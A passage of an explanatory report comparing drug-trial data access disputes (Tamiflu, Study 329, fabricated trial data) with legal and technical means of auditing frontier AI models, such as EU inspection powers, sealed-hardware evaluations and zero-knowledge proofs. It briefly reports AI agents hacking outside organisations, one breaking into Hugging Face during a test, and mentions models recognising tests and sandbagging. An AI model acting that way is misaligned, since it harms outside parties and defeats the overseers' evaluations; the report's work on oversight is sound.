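Genentech (2014), a member of the Roche group, replied that the reviewers had used only 20 of the 77 available trials, ignored observational studies of ordinary patients, and failed to use the patient-level data the company had offered. The first two complaints are fairly weak, because the reviewers had deliberately limited themselves to randomised, placebo-controlled trials. In observational studies, doctors choose who gets the drug, so the treated patients may have been likely to do better even without it. The third complaint is stronger, because patient-level data allow more precise estimates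 and comparisons between types of patient.

In October 2014 Roche followed with a detailed response accusing the reviewers of "basic errors", according to the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine at Oxford (CEBM, 2014), whose director was one of the reviewers. Other critics pointed out that most trial patients were otherwise healthy and had mild illness, so few would have developed serious complications even without the drug. CEBM also reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention kept recommending the drug, and that England's chief medical officer said she would stockpile it again.

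More access changed what people were arguing about but did not end the dispute. A later analysis reached a more favourable conclusion about complications. In a comment published by the Science Media Centre, a Cochrane reviewer said the data were the same and only the interpretation differed. The new analysis accepted a case as pneumonia if the patient had received antibiotics, while the Cochrane group did not. The reviewer added that the FDA does not allow Roche to claim that Tamiflu reduces complications. By 2016, according to *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, the two sides agreed the drug shortens symptoms by up to a day. Observational studies suggested it also saves the lives of severely ill patients, but no randomised trials were available to test this.

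Reading the full reports also lowered the reviewers' opinion of the trials. Some of them compared documents of different lengths about the same Tamiflu trials and found more risk of bias when the documents contained more information. An evaluator who reads only the article may therefore miss problems that the full report would reveal.

### Study 329

From 1994 to 1998, SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), ran a trial called Study 329 at 12 psychiatric centres in the United States and Canada. The trial randomly assigned 275 adolescents with major depression to eight weeks of paroxetine (sold as Paxil), the older antidepressant imipramine, or a placebo. In 2001 the psychiatrist Martin Keller and 21 co-authors reported that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective" for depression in adolescents.

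A year later, an FDA officer who had reviewed the trial called it a "failed trial" because neither drug was significantly better than the placebo. Retraction Watch's *Re-analysis of controversial Paxil study shows drug ineffective and unsafe for teens* (2015) reports that doctors wrote more than two million Paxil prescriptions for American children and adolescents that year, although the FDA had not approved it for them. Access had let the FDA reach a sceptical conclusion, but GSK's marketing still described the trial as showing "remarkable" effectiveness and safety.

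In 2013 a group of researchers called on companies to correct misreported trials, and said outsiders should do it if the companies would not. GSK did not offer to correct Study 329. The study report was already on GSK's website, and the company gave a team of outside researchers access to the patient datasets through a remote computer. After negotiation, it added about 77,000 pages of case report forms. The team published its re-analysis in the BMJ as *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015).

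The team's calculations of effectiveness agreed with those in the company's study report. Average scores on a depression scale from 0 to 52 fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on the placebo. If the three treatments had been equally effective, differences at least this large would have arisen by chance about one time in five. The protocol had set 4 points as the smallest difference that would matter to patients, and paroxetine's advantage over the placebo was 1.6.

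The disagreement came from the choice of outcomes. None of the outcomes in the protocol showed a significant benefit. The significant results in the 2001 article came from four others, which the company had not included in any version of the protocol. According to the study report, these four were part of an analysis plan written about two months before anyone knew which patients had received which treatment. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for this plan but never received it. The study report compared the groups on 28 outcomes. If those had been unrelated, a useless drug would have had a 76 per cent chance of appearing to work on at least one.

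The three records also differed in the harms they recorded. An adverse event is any harmful change in a patient's health during a trial, whether or not the drug caused it.

| | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Patients with suicidal or self-injuring behaviour** | | | |
| Journal article, 2001 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's study report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Re-analysis, 2015 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
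| **All adverse events** | | | |
| Journal article, 2001 | 265 | 340 | 207 |
| Company's study report | 338 | 493 | 277 |
| Re-analysis, 2015 | 481 | 552 | 330 |

Several decisions had made the harms hard to see. The company's coding system classified most suicidal events as "emotional lability", a phrase that suggests mood swings. Keller and colleagues omitted any event that affected 5 per cent of patients or fewer, so a common problem could be left out if doctors described it in several ways. They also combined psychiatric problems with headaches and dizziness under "nervous system", which gave 115 events on paroxetine and 65 on the placebo, less than two to one. Without the headaches and dizziness, the totals were 61 and 15, or about four to one.

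The corrected count of suicidal patients makes chance a much less plausible explanation for the difference between the groups. If paroxetine had no effect, the chance that at least five of the six suicidal patients counted in the article's paroxetine and placebo groups were on paroxetine would be about one in eight. The chance that at least 11 of the 13 counted in the re-analysis were on it would be about one in 80. Le Noury and colleagues did not do such a test, because they knew of no valid way to interpret one for harms. They also acknowledge that the numbers would change if other researchers classified some cases differently, and name three patients in particular.

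The team concluded that the study report was enough to check effectiveness but that checking harms required the case report forms. Its figures suggest the study report was more useful for checking harms than this implies. Most of the extra events came from reclassifying the doctors' original descriptions, using an appendix to the study report, and from including the weeks when patients were coming off the drugs. The forms then revealed another 23 events, 12 of them psychiatric, among the 31 paroxetine patients whose forms the team checked. The company had failed to copy these events into its lists, so nobody could have found them in the study report.

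The team read the forms of only 93 of the 275 patients, which took about a thousand hours. The remote computer showed one page at a time and did not allow printing, so separate coders could not easily work from copies. At least 1,000 pages were missing. The team chose patients who had left the trial or become suicidal, so the rate of omissions it found may not apply to the other patients.

Nine of the original 22 authors expressed "strong disagreement" with the re-analysis. They defended their handling of side effects, denied that the article was ghostwritten, and argued that "misreported" was unfair by the standards of either 2001 or 2015. Their defence is more persuasive on side effects, where classification involves judgement, than on effectiveness, because a protocol in 1994 was already meant to commit researchers to measuring particular outcomes. Two members of the re-analysis team had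 worked for people suing GSK or another drug company. That is a good reason to check the team's decisions, and the team published its data so that others could.

Correcting the public record has been slow. In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawfully promoting paroxetine for adolescents. The journal did not attach a warning to the article until 2025, by which time other papers had cited it 451 times, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). In March 2026 a judge dismissed a lawsuit seeking to force a retraction. The journal had still not finished its own review the following month, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026).

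### False data that only spreadsheets revealed

The re-analysts of Study 329 assumed that most of the patient records were genuine. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, wanted to know how often trial records are not genuine. Carlisle's *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2020) describes his checks on 526 trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. He obtained a spreadsheet of patient-level data for 153 of them.

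He found false data in 67 of the trials with spreadsheets (44 per cent) and in 6 of the 373 without (2 per cent). He judged 40 of the trials with spreadsheets and 3 of those without to be so flawed that they were worthless, and called these "zombie" trials. His definition of false data included copied figures, impossible values and wrong calculations, so it covered some honest mistakes as well as fraud.

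Spreadsheets help expose invented patients because people who make them up often copy and alter real ones. The copying leaves patterns in the rows even when the averages look normal. Carlisle had edited one trial through five revisions, and the journal had published it, before he saw its spreadsheet of 536 rows. When he sorted the rows by age, height and weight, he found blocks of copied data. Researchers on another trial explained that a medical student had made up the data.

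The trials whose spreadsheets Carlisle saw already differed from the others, so the comparison doesn't show that seeing the spreadsheets made him 20 times as likely to detect false data, although he suggests this himself. Until March 2019 he requested spreadsheets only when something already looked suspicious, such as text copied from another paper or a history of false data from the same authors. He obtained 16 from 314 trials in that period, and 8 of them contained false data. After that, the journal requested spreadsheets for all trials from seven countries that submitted many papers, including China, Egypt and Japan. False data may have been more common among the trials with spreadsheets, which would raise the 44 per cent even if the spreadsheets were no help.

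A fairer comparison uses all the trials from one country before and after the change, whether or not Carlisle saw their spreadsheets. He found false data in 4 of 47 trials from mainland China before the change and 23 of 49 after it. Chinese research is unlikely to have become so much worse in a few months, so access to the spreadsheets probably explains most of the increase. But Carlisle made the judgements alone and knew where each trial came from. He acknowledges that his expectations may have influenced him, and that he sometimes found false data only on a second or third look.

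The 2 per cent figure measures how often Carlisle found false data, not how often it was there, so it should not reassure readers of trials without spreadsheets. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) reports that the journal later requested the data and statistical code of every randomised trial it sent for peer review, for nine months from June 2023. Asking everyone removes the selection by country and suspicion, but authors with something to hide can still decline.

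Patient-level data can reveal fabrication, but it can't prove that the patients existed, because a careful forger could generate plausible records without copying any rows. Confirming that a patient was real requires a visit to the clinic, which inspectors can make but journal editors usually cannot.

### Europe's publication policy

The EMA began releasing study reports on request in 2010. In October 2014, six months after the Cochrane review of Tamiflu, it adopted a policy of publishing reports for new medicines without waiting for a request. The policy covered applications from January 2015, and the first reports appeared in October 2016. Anyone who registers can read them on screen, and researchers can download them for non-commercial use.

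Companies can propose redactions of commercially confidential information, but they must justify each one, and the EMA makes the final decision. In 2018 the agency said that 0.01 per cent of the first 1.3 million published pages contained such redactions. That figure excludes changes made to protect patients' identities, which can be much more extensive. By comparison, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its assessment. Drug companies also went to court to stop the EMA from releasing reports on request, but the European Union's highest court ruled in the agency's favour in January 2020.

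The policy has worked less reliably than planned. The EMA suspended most publication in December 2018, when Britain's departure from the European Union forced it to move from London to Amsterdam. It later made an exception for COVID-19 medicines. It resumed publication in September 2023, starting with medicines that contained new active substances, and planned to add other applications in stages. The policy's second phase, which would cover patient-level data, has not taken effect. A reader in Europe can therefore often check whether a company changed a trial's main outcome, but not whether it copied every adverse event from the forms.

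### Privacy and hostile re-analysis

Removing names does not always make a patient anonymous. Study 329 had an average of 23 patients at each centre. Dividing them by sex and by year of age, from 12 to 18, gives 14 groups averaging fewer than two patients each. A neighbour who knew that a 15-year-old girl had taken part might be able to identify her record and learn that she had attempted suicide. The risk is greater in trials of rare diseases.

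This is a good reason to keep patient-level data off the open internet, but not to refuse access to researchers who accept legal duties of confidentiality. GSK's remote computer was a reasonable compromise in principle, but its restrictions made thorough checking so slow that the team gave up on two-thirds of the forms. A secure room with several screens, or printed copies that could not leave the building, would have protected the patients and hindered the research less.

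Companies also fear that opponents will search their data for an alarming result. The fear is reasonable, because a critic who runs many tests can find a false result by chance, just as a sponsor can. Someone who tests a harmless drug for 20 unrelated side effects has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one apparent danger. A false alarm could lead patients to stop taking a medicine they need.

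European regulators raised such concerns in *Open Clinical Trial Data for All* (Eichler, Abadie and colleagues, 2012), a reply to Doshi and colleagues. They favoured more openness, but wanted protection for patients and proper standards for outside analyses. One obvious standard is that critics, like sponsors, should fix their plan before they see the results. Le Noury and colleagues submitted a plan to GSK in October 2013, and GSK approved it that December. They followed the company's original protocol on effectiveness, which left them little room to choose a convenient outcome. They had more freedom on harms because the protocol did not specify how to classify them, but they did most of the classification without knowing which drug each patient had taken.

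There was little sign at the time that hostile researchers were overwhelming companies with re-analyses. A review cited by Retraction Watch found only 37 published re-analyses of clinical trials, five of them by people unconnected with the original report. About a third of the 37 led to a different interpretation from the original. Researchers may be more likely to re-analyse trials they already doubt, so the proportion might not be as high across all trials.

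## Legal powers of access and inspection without handing over the model

Unlike drug companies, AI companies need no regulator's approval to release a product, and outside evaluators have worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI only by invitation. European law now lets officials demand access to a model. Engineers are developing ways to check some claims about a model while its owner keeps the weights secret, which would give companies less reason to refuse inspection.

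### What the European Commission can demand

Under Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose AI models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude. It can do so to check compliance with the Act when the company's documents are not enough, or to investigate a risk large enough to matter across the Union. The Commission can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

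Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with turnover of €10 billion that refused access would therefore risk a fine of up to €300 million.

The Act doesn't specify how deep the access can go. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which came into force on 10 August, does. It allows the Commission to demand the model's weights, access to the systems that host it, and permission to inspect and change the system's state while using it. The Commission's access can match or exceed that of the company's own employees. The Commission can also set minimum speeds, so a company cannot comply by offering a connection too slow to use.

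On paper, this power goes well beyond the access Transluce or METR has negotiated. An evaluator with access to the hosting systems could use hashes to check that customers get the same weights it tested. The Commission has a separate power to request documents, which applies to claims about process.

The Commission can also make a company switch off logging that would record the Commission's tests, as far as needed to keep them confidential. Bucknall and colleagues argue that without such privacy, it is hard to fully trust an evaluator's independence or results.

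When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider any contracts the expert had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. This is sensible, but it could count against the organisations with the most experience of working inside these companies. The rules do not ban them, and the Commission can also appoint members of the scientific panel that advises it on the Act.

The public may learn much less than the Commission. In proceedings that could lead to a fine, the Commission generally has to keep business secrets confidential. But it can require a company to justify each claim of secrecy and briefly describe every passage the company removes. It can also overrule the company if there is an overriding interest in disclosure. No outside body checked Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment in this way.

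### The first requests and the dispute over testing

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies whose models pose the greatest risks had to answer extra questions. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models.

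Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin (2026), who relays the Euronews report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient.

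Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face during a test. If the exemption applies, the Commission could examine a released model but might have no power to examine the test in which an earlier version escaped. However, Article 55 requires companies with the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks that arise from development as well as from use. That is a good argument for covering a test that harms an outside company, but a court may have to settle the question.

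A European Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could evaluate models and, in extreme cases, restrict or recall them (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission is publicly known to have used its new powers only to request information, so nobody yet knows how well its powers over weights and hosting systems will work. The AI Office is asking experts for advice on embedded evaluations, according to the Commission's *Call for participants*.

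### The code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but companies that don't sign must show compliance another way.

Under the code's safety and security chapter, companies must have qualified independent evaluators test the riskiest models before release. The two main exceptions are for a model at least as safe as one already assessed and for a company that searched early for a qualified evaluator but could not find one. The second exception is understandable while there are few evaluators, but it gives a company little reason to help the field grow.

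Once a model is released, the code requires companies to give independent evaluators free access to its most capable version, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies must not train on the evaluators' questions without permission, or retaliate against those who test responsibly and publish what they find. This protection resembles the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024. But companies choose the evaluators, and the code does not guarantee access to weights or training data.

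### California, New York and the White House Accord

American rules give outsiders much weaker rights. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and report to what extent outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Developers can redact trade secrets, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

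SB 53 gives evaluators no right to test a model, but it makes some false claims riskier for developers by prohibiting materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protecting employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, also relies on published safety plans and incident reports. It will require developers to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

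The White House Accord is voluntary. In December 2026, Reuters reported in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors before they know what standards the auditors will apply.

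| Arrangement | Who gets access | What they can examine | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission and experts it appoints | Up to weights, hosting systems and employee-level access | Yes |
| EU code of practice | Evaluators the company chooses | The strongest version, chain of thought, and a version with few safeguards | Voluntary to sign |
| SB 53 | No outside evaluator | The state receives incident reports and risk summaries | Yes |
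| RAISE Act | No outside evaluator | The state receives incident reports | Yes, from 2027 |
| White House Accord | Auditors the company hires | Whatever the company agrees with them | No |

A company that hires its own auditor can look for a lenient one. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms and a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one that supervises accounting firms in the United States. The proposed body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for poor work.

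### The security case against wide access

Companies argue that each person given deep access is one more whom a spy could bribe or hack. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, sets out these dangers. It draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including evaluators and people from AI companies. Its matrix rates how much each type of access would help someone cause each type of harm. The table shows some of the ratings.

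| Type of access | Stealing the model | Tampering with the model | Getting past safeguards | Accidental leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending questions and reading replies | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading weights and internal activity | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Changing weights or safeguards | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not applicable | Medium | Low | High |
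| Computers that run the model | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

A "high" rating means that the access would be a main route to the harm, not that the harm is likely. An evaluator who can read the weights could do enormous damage by leaking them, but the matrix doesn't estimate how often evaluators leak anything. Hurel and colleagues describe the ratings as indicative and some of the threats as hypothetical.

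The leak of Meta's LLaMA model is close to the situation companies fear. In February 2023, Meta gave copies of the model to approved researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. An evaluator who instead works on the company's own computers, with no means of exporting files, is much less likely to cause such a leak.

Shutting out a few evaluators would do little to prevent others from training models on a system's outputs, because ordinary customers can attempt this too. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used large numbers of automated API requests to train a model on OpenAI's outputs.

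Hurel and colleagues oppose blanket restrictions. They recommend access that expires automatically, security checks on evaluators, and environments from which nobody can export data. They also recommend logging and reviewing evaluators' sessions, which conflicts with the evaluators' need for secrecy. Their study does not cover access by regulators, so it doesn't address the Commission's power to switch logging off. As a compromise, a third party could hold the logs and open them only after a suspected theft.

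Google supported the RUSI project, although the report does not necessarily represent Google's views. Google has an interest in the subject because it has models to protect and sells one of the security technologies the report recommends. The report gives a reason for each rating, so readers can challenge individual ratings, but there is little public data to test them against.

### Running the model and the test in sealed hardware

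Google sells confidential computing, which relies on trusted execution environments, or enclaves, that keep data encrypted in memory while the processor works on it. In August 2026, Google announced that evaluators had used an enclave to test a Gemini model (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). Google could not see the test questions, and the evaluators could not see the weights.

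*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to derive a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

When the enclave starts, it hashes each layer of software as it loads and signs the list of hashes, which is then called an attestation. The company and the evaluator each send the enclave a fresh random number to include, which prevents anyone from reusing an old attestation. They then compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed to run. If the software is open source and always compiles to the same file, either side can compile it and compute the correct hash.

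The company then sends its weights to the enclave over an encrypted connection, and the evaluator sends the questions. The enclave runs only code that both sides have approved. It releases the results to the recipients both sides have agreed on, and then shuts down.

Each side may also want to hide parts of its code. The enclave can allow this by restricting the hidden parts to approved basic operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, that cannot send data out. The evaluator then knows that the hidden code can't leak the questions, without knowing exactly what it does.

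The pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model, on questions about weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The questions came from a part of AILuminate, a benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons, that no model had ever processed. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) decrypted and judged the replies. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own secret questions. An earlier trial with Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute in 2024 had used only public material, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

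The protection was weaker than the full design. Google could not replace all of its code with open-source components in time, so AVERI agreed to let some of it run without inspection. Outsiders also could not reproduce the operating system's hash by compiling it themselves. A Google service signed and checked the attestation. The design assumes that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer won't conspire against the user, but here Google was the cloud company and also owned the model under test. AVERI therefore had to trust Google more than it would have if another company had hosted the enclave.

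*Double Blind Evals* reports no safety scores for Gemini, so the pilot is evidence about the method rather than the model. A full version could establish that particular software ran a particular test and produced a particular score, but not that customers get the same model. To establish that, the company would have to hash the weights inside the enclave, run its public service in sealed hardware too, and show that the hashes match. Running a test in an enclave also doesn't show whether the questions were good, and a model that recognises tests can still do so in sealed hardware.

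According to Trask and colleagues, encryption adds less than 5 per cent to the computing required, but legal agreements and code review took much more effort. Code review could be a serious problem for investigators who have to change their methods as they learn more, as the auditors in the sandbagging game did. Getting each new piece of code approved could use up most of a short evaluation.

### Looking inside a model without copying it

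The Gemini pilot kept the questions secret but still judged the model by its replies. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes a way to study a model's internal activity as well. The evaluator would work on sealed hardware through a standard interface that provides measurements but not the weights. A controlled exit would limit how much information leaves.

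If a model had a trillion one-byte weights and the exit allowed one megabyte a day, copying the whole model would take a million days, or about 2,700 years. But a company's most valuable training trick might fit on a single page, so the exit also has to control what kind of information leaves. According to the paper, the underlying hardware is ready for use, but the measuring interface is still a design that needs to be built and tested.

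A similar arrangement could help with process claims. *Auditor in a box* describes an open-source language model that runs in sealed hardware, reads private records and carries out only the instructions that both sides have agreed on. For example, it could search a company's logs for gaps in monitoring and report how many it found without revealing the logs. Its developers have released working code. The result would still depend on the model interpreting the records correctly and the company supplying all of them.

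### Proving a score with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer could use one to prove to an evaluator that its model scored 870 out of 1,000 on a test while keeping the weights secret. The evaluator would not have to trust a chip manufacturer.

The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, which works much like a hash and prevents the developer from changing them later. The evaluator then sends the questions. The developer runs the model on them and produces a proof that the answers and score came from the committed weights. Anyone with the commitment, the questions and the proof can check the result.

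Checking is fast because there are shortcuts for verifying a calculation without repeating it. A language model spends most of its effort multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose the developer claims that A × B = C. The evaluator picks a random column of numbers, r, and checks whether

A × (B × r) = C × r

If C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. When each number can take q possible values, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/q, and proof systems use a q with dozens of digits. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, ordinary multiplication takes about 69 billion steps, while the check takes about 50 million. To do this check directly, the evaluator would need to see the weights. A zero-knowledge system lets the developer prove that a similar check succeeds on the committed weights without revealing them.

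Producing the proof is much slower than running the model. "zkLLM" (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports that proving one run of a model with 13 billion weights took just under 15 minutes and produced a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a trillion-weight model would need about 19 hours per answer. A test with 1,000 questions would then take around 19,000 hours of processor time, or about $38,000 at $2 an hour. This is a very rough estimate, and newer methods may be faster. It suggests that a company could afford to prove an important test score, but not every reply to a customer.

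A provider could still prove that a random sample of its replies came from the advertised model. Suppose it secretly uses a cheaper model for 10 per cent of its replies, and a tester demands proofs for 50 replies chosen at random after the provider has sent them. The chance that all 50 came from the advertised model is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 per cent. Sampling could therefore detect the swap to a previous version of Qwen that API-TAIL missed completely. But these proof systems usually round a model's numbers to use exact arithmetic, and the rounded model may occasionally reply differently from the one customers use. The provider would have to serve the rounded version, or the tester would have to allow for small differences.

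A zero-knowledge proof, like sealed hardware, doesn't show whether the test itself is good. The developer also sees the questions, so the evaluator needs new ones for the next model. For open-ended answers, the proof can't establish that a reply was harmless unless someone specifies exactly how to grade it. The evaluator can grade the replies afterward, but then the proof shows only that the model produced them, and readers have to judge the grading separately.

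### Four levels of assurance

The table sets out what an auditor could conclude at each of Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Status in January 2026 | What an auditor could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best existing practice, recommended for all advanced developers | A particular system has certain properties, if the company's information is accurate |
| AAL-2 | A near-term goal for the leading developers | The company's wider safety practices support its claims, with less reliance on its statements |
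| AAL-3 | Not yet feasible | The claims hold across the company's relevant systems and processes, with few untested assumptions |
| AAL-4 | Not yet feasible | The company is not deceiving the auditor about anything significant |

METR's evaluation of GPT-5 resembled AAL-1, because its conclusions depended on OpenAI's answers to the assurance checklist. METR's work inside Anthropic was closer to AAL-2, since METR could compare the company's claims with internal records and interview staff. But METR still relied on Anthropic's scores for models it could not run. Article 92 could give the Commission enough access for an AAL-2 audit even if a company did not want one.

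Sealed hardware and zero-knowledge proofs could remove some of the assumptions that keep an audit from reaching AAL-3. An auditor would no longer need to trust a company's statement about which model produced a score. AAL-4 is much harder because the auditor also has to rule out models that the company never mentioned. If a company has 100,000 AI chips and runs an undeclared model on 1,000 of them, a perfect attestation from the other 99,000 will not reveal it. The auditor would need a reliable count of the company's chips and a way to verify what each one was doing.
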